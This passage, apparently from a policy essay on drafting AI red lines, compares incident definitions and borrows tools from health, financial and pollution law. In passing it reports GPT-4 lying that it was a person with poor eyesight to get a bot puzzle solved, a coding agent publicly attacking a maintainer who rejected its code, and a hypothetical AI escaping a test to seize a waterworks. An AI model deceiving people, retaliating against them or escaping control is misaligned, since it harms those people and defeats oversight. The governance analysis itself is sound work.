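The second point is probably decisive. The drafters had good reason to single out a model that deceives its developer, since the developer is normally the one who can correct it or switch it off. But an outsider can also usefully check a model, and the maintainer was deciding whether to accept its code into real software.

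The founding examples do not explain why the definition covers only deception of the developer, because they include deception of an outsider. Among its evidence of models evading oversight, the committee described a test in which GPT-4 tried to hire an online worker to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Legislators had this example available and still wrote a definition that excludes it. The definition also excludes most behaviour that evaluators deliberately provoke.

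Earlier texts come closer to covering the July attack. The vetoed SB 1047 covered incidents in which a model autonomously did something other than what a user had asked, if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A developer could argue that the attack only revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. The early version of New York's Act avoided that problem, because it required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". Under that wording, the question would be whether anyone learned from the attack that the model was more dangerous than they had thought.

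The EU definition would probably not apply either, since the attack caused no serious harm and had no obvious link to an obligation that protects fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues considered a similar case in their table, the coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. Their flowchart classified the case as an alert, meaning that governments should share information about it but need not coordinate a response. An alert seems about right for the July attack too. California's definition has no such middle category, so an incident that falls short of "critical" need not be reported.

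## How can a red line start from an incident without being limited to it?

Legislators could widen California's definition to cover the July attack, or restore the words "course of conduct". But there are good reasons to keep a red line narrow.

### Why a narrow line may be better

A red line is useful only if people can tell when someone has crossed it. A government that accuses another of a breach has to convince third countries, which is easier if the rule names an act that investigators can verify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with making biological weapons. The phrase identifies a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

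A government may also refuse to join a treaty if it can't foresee what the ban will cover. A narrow ban that every country with advanced AI accepts could prevent more harm than a wide one that two of them reject. And if a breach can lead to prison, people need fair warning of what is banned.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is looser than an absolute ban. Participants were split on whether red lines are a good idea, but almost all favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how far they have automated their research.

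One participant, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule leaves less room for clever excuses. But a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. If a treaty restricted any model that scores above 90% on a certain programming test, inspectors could easily check the score, but a company might automate its research with a model that scores 80%.

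The interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. Only five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, so support for transparency does not imply rejection of red lines.

The case for narrow lines supports conditions that people can test and foresee, but not conditions included only because the first incident happened to meet them. A rule can also be both broad and usable, as Canfil's experiment and the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons suggest. A treaty could place a broad duty on governments and define a narrower crime for individuals.

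### What governments did after SARS

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations began with an incident but went well beyond it. The 1969 regulations were meant to stop the spread of six diseases, including cholera, plague and smallpox, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. In 2003 a new disease, SARS, spread between countries. Governments responded in 2005 by adopting a general test instead of just adding SARS to the list.

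CDC's *International Health Regulations*, a page from the US public health agency, explains the test. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the answer to any two of these questions is yes:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

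The regulations still treat SARS specially. An annex, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, lists it as one of four diseases that countries must always report. The annex then applies the general test to any other event of potential international concern, even if the cause is unknown. The rule therefore always covers the disease that prompted it, but can also cover events unlike it.

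Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduces, also gives governments 24 hours after assessing an event to report it if it "may constitute" an emergency, so they don't have to wait for proof. Gomez and colleagues would use similar triggers for AI when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The theft of a dangerous model's weights could meet all three conditions.

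Such a broad trigger produces false alarms. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) applied the four questions to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts separately judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The test would have flagged 44 of the 46 that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not, so nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms.

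Vague words caused most of the trouble. Answers to the question about seriousness matched the experts' view only half the time, compared with 96% for the one about travel and trade. The test was not designed for drug resistance, which is a slow problem, but there was no strong evidence that it did worse on the 54 events that involved it. The study was simpler than real life, because one investigator applied the questions strictly and no government had to worry about its tourist trade.

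Edelstein and colleagues think the false alarms are acceptable, since missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse and countries send few reports. The same error rate would be too high for accusations of crossing a red line, which could lead to sanctions. An AI treaty could therefore use a broad test for what governments must report and a stricter one for what counts as a breach.

For the ban itself to apply before anyone is hurt, the drafters have to write that into the text. In the dispute over the Danube dam, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia broke the law only when it diverted the river in October 1992, not during the preceding months of construction. Similarly, if a treaty bans only causing a disaster, preparing one isn't a breach. Drafters can solve this by also prohibiting attempts, or a dangerous step such as taking control of a power station.

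Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes drawing red lines even earlier, around a model's priorities. Lee made seven models choose between values such as security and fairness in thousands of scenarios. A model crosses one proposed line if it chooses security in at least 95% of the scenarios where security is an option, and one of the seven did. Lee argues that bans on particular outputs always come too late, because people add them after seeing or imagining the harm. But Lee set the thresholds largely by what was unusual among those seven models, so the small sample could limit the rule much as a first incident can. Lee also accepts that researchers need to test whether a model's choices in these scenarios predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

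### Examples that leave the list open

Drafters can write a general ban and follow it with examples that they expressly call non-exhaustive. The examples show readers the core cases without limiting the ban to them. The health regulations come with *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*, which are "not binding" and only help people interpret the four questions.

The choice of examples matters as much as the label. If a ban lists attacks on power stations, gas pipelines and dams, a lawyer can use *ejusdem generis* to argue that it covers only physical infrastructure. Adding a payment system and a medical database makes that argument much harder. The drafters could also state that a new case need not resemble any of the examples. That would make the ban's scope less certain, and delegates in 1948 rejected an open list of acts of genocide partly for this reason.

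Drafters can also agree on the answers to a set of hypothetical cases. WHO added case scenarios to its guidance on the health regulations, and in 2009 researchers asked 193 national offices whether ten fictitious events required a report. Negotiators could run a similar exercise before they adopt an AI treaty. If their own advisers give different answers, the wording needs more work.

The cases should differ from one another as much as possible. In the sixteen-rules example, two very different incidents were enough to eliminate every rule except the widest. Real incidents that varied may take decades to occur, but negotiators can invent varied cases in an afternoon. The list should also include some cases that fall outside the ban, to show where it stops.

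Agreed cases can carry legal weight. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an agreement that all the parties make in connection with a treaty is part of its context, so interpreters must consider it from the start. An example in one delegate's speech is only preparatory work. But governments may dispute every case and drop the hardest ones to save the treaty. Advisers may later treat the remaining cases as a complete list unless the parties state otherwise.

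### Adding up small harms

An *aggregation clause* requires people to count related small incidents together. The EU has one in its rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), several minor incidents count as one major incident if they:

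1. occur at least twice within six months
2. have the same apparent root cause
3. together meet the test for a major incident.

Suppose a bank with two million customers has three outages in five months, all caused by the same faulty software. Each affects a critical service for three hours and hits a different 40,000 customers. An incident like this is normally major if it passes two of the regulation's thresholds. Each outage passes the downtime threshold of more than two hours, but not the customer threshold of more than 100,000 customers or 10% of the total. Together the outages affect 120,000 customers, so the bank must report them.

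All but the smallest firms must check every month for repeated incidents with a similar cause. The European Commission reasons that such incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. EU cybersecurity law has an almost identical clause, reproduced in Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024).

An AI red line would need a different time window. If an AI system stole $1.2 billion over two years, as in the earlier example, a clause that counted only six months of losses would reach about $300 million, well below California's threshold. "Root cause" is also harder to define for AI. If "the model" counts as the cause, almost everything that goes wrong with a popular chatbot becomes one incident, but if incidents must share the same technical fault, similar harms may never be grouped. Gomez and colleagues suggest also grouping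 incidents that involve the same capability or context, with a different time window for each.

DORA's clause works within one firm, so it would not combine harms from several developers. The EU's AI Act adds up harm across countries through the concept of a *widespread infringement*. One part of the definition, quoted in draft guidance by the European Commission (2025), requires harms to have common features, come from the same operator and occur in at least three member states at the same time. That would help with a harmful product sold across Europe but not with one that harms a million people in a single country.

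International law also allows aggregation. Under Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a series of actions can be wrongful when taken together, as a *composite act*. Suppose a treaty bans the systematic use of AI to steal from the public, and a tribunal decides that a hundred thefts count as systematic. The breach occurs with the hundredth theft, but lawyers then date it back to the first, as long as the treaty already bound the state. The state can't avoid responsibility by arguing that each theft was minor.

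Article 15 applies only if the rule defines the wrong as a series of acts. Genocide and apartheid qualify, but repeated breaches of an ordinary rule do not automatically add up to a separate, larger breach, so the drafters of a red line have to use a word such as "systematic" or refer to a series of acts. Even then, nobody can be sure a breach has begun until enough harm has accumulated, which makes composite acts more useful for assigning responsibility than for stopping harm early. Article 15 also concerns what states do, so to cover thefts by a private company, the treaty would need to require governments to take reasonable care to prevent them.

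### Limits on a continuing harm

Aggregation still requires incidents that can be counted. For an ongoing condition, such as distress among chatbot users, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance limits*. Financial regulators already use this idea. Banks expect some fraud, so they track their losses against a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. An AI regulator could likewise respond when a harm becomes unusually common or severe.

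This requires a lot of preparation. Developers must first agree on what they are counting. For example, OpenAI's figures on users in distress can't be compared with Anthropic's on disempowering conversations. Companies then need to measure the harm continuously instead of publishing an occasional study. No one can establish a normal level and set a limit until both steps are done. If regulators skip these steps, each company will in effect choose its own baseline.

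A poorly chosen baseline can make a red line ineffective. If a regulator acts only when the rate of harm is 25% higher than in the previous quarter, a rate that grows by 10% every quarter will never trigger a response, even though it will more than double in two years (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A fixed baseline avoids this problem but still allows whatever harm existed at the start, so the regulator also needs an absolute maximum.

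A tolerance limit isn't a red line in the strict sense, because it permits some harm. But a treaty could place an absolute ban on continuing to run a system unchanged after the harm has passed the limit.

### A second law for slow harm

If sudden and gradual harm are too hard to fit into one rule, drafters can write two. The EU does this for industrial pollution. In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin over nearby towns, and in 1982 the European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive on major accidents. Under the Seveso rules, companies that store large amounts of dangerous substances must plan for fires, explosions and leaks. A separate law, the Industrial Emissions Directive, covers the pollution that plants release in normal operation. Operators need a permit that limits their emissions, and they must monitor what they emit.

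Each law can then use methods suited to its problem, such as emergency plans for explosions and annual emissions limits for chimneys that smoke every day. Neither method does much about the other problem. For AI, one treaty could ban the acts most likely to cause a sudden catastrophe, and separate rules could require companies to measure and limit gradual harm. The ban could stay narrow enough for governments to accept, without anyone treating it as the whole of AI law.

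The second law may never be passed, because a disaster creates pressure for the first one, while gradual harm may never create similar pressure. A harm can also be left out of both laws if each is read as leaving it to the other, much as Russia argued that a toxin belonged under a different treaty. Governments could reduce both risks by negotiating the two laws together and requiring every reported harm to be referred to at least one of the responsible bodies.

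The Seveso rules also show why a treaty needs scheduled reviews. European legislators extended them after disasters at Bhopal in 1984 and Basel in 1986, and again after a cyanide spill in Romania, a fireworks explosion in the Netherlands and a fertiliser explosion in France. Each extension came after people had already been harmed. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* describes a more regular process, in which WHO evaluates how well the reporting test works. WHO carried out the first evaluation in 2009 and 2010, without waiting for the test to miss a disaster.

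A review can narrow a rule as well as widen it, since it gives governments that dislike a ban another chance to weaken it. Reviewers will also tend to miss gaps in the rule if they look only at cases the rule covered. They should sample incidents that officials decided were outside the rule and ask whether the rule, given its purpose, should have covered them. This is another reason to require reports of incidents beyond those the ban prohibits.

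### Redrafting a red line

A fictional incident shows how these tools fit together. One night, a government's AI system breaks into the waterworks of a neighbouring country and wrecks the pumps in nine cities. About 400,000 people have no clean water for a week, and 60 die. Governments want a treaty to protect people from AI attacks on services they need to survive. Their first draft reads:

> No state may use an AI system to make a sudden attack on another state's water supply that causes physical damage and kills at least 50 people.

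The draft covers the attack perfectly. The drafters then go through its conditions one at a time:

| Feature of the attack | Does the purpose need it? | Change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A state was responsible | No, people need water whoever the attacker is | Cover everyone |
| It crossed a border | No, though some governments may resist rules about events at home | Remove |
| It happened in one night | No | Add up related acts over a year |
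| It broke the pumps | No, people can lose their water without any damage | Remove |
| It hit the water supply | No, people also need power and medical care | Name a general class, with examples |
| It killed 60 people | Partly, because the rule should ignore trivial outages | Measure lost service instead of deaths |
| The attacker had no permission | Yes, this separates an attack from ordinary operation | Keep |
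| An AI system did it | Yes, other laws deal with ordinary hacking | Keep |

To measure lost service, the drafters use *person-days*. One person who goes without a service for one day loses one person-day, so the original attack cost 400,000 × 7 = 2.8 million. The second draft reads:

> Nobody may operate an AI system that, without the service operator's permission, (a) takes control of a service people need to survive, or (b) deprives people of such services for at least 100,000 person-days within twelve months. Related acts count together. Such services include water, electricity and emergency medical care, but a service need not resemble these to qualify.

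Part (a) requires no harm, and part (b) can cover gradual harm. Five cases show the difference:

| Case | First draft | Second draft | Should the treaty cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang's AI system locks a water company's computers in the gang's own country. The pumps are undamaged, but 100,000 people lose water for five days (500,000 person-days). | No | Yes | Yes |
| A state's AI system cuts off power to 2,000 people in a neighbouring country every day for a year (730,000 person-days). | No | Yes | Yes |
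| A company's AI system escapes from a test and takes control of a foreign waterworks. Engineers stop it before anyone loses water. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A water company's own AI system schedules repairs badly, and 100,000 people lose water for three days (300,000 person-days). | No | No | No, ordinary utility regulation can deal with it |
| Criminals hijack a power plant. A government's AI system takes back control without waiting for the owner's permission, and cuts power to 150,000 people for a day to prevent an explosion. | No | Yes | No |

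The first draft misses all three cases that the treaty should cover. The second covers them but also wrongly bans the rescue of the power plant. If the drafters banned only "hostile" or "intentional" acts to fix this, they would exempt the company whose system escaped from a test, because nobody there meant any harm.

A better fix is a specific exclusion for emergency action to stop an attack already under way, as long as the government does no more than necessary and reports the action within 24 hours. This works like the permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and everything else in the definition stays prohibited in all circumstances. But an attacker could also invoke the exclusion, since a state that seizes its neighbour's power grid could claim to be rescuing it. The drafters could limit the exclusion to services in the government's own territory, or require the consent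 of the country where the service is.

The second draft is also too broad to be a criminal offence as written. An engineer could break it without knowing that the system had escaped, so a criminal version should require that the person knew of the danger or was reckless about it. The government's own duty could be to take reasonable care to prevent such incidents, whether or not it could prosecute anyone afterwards.
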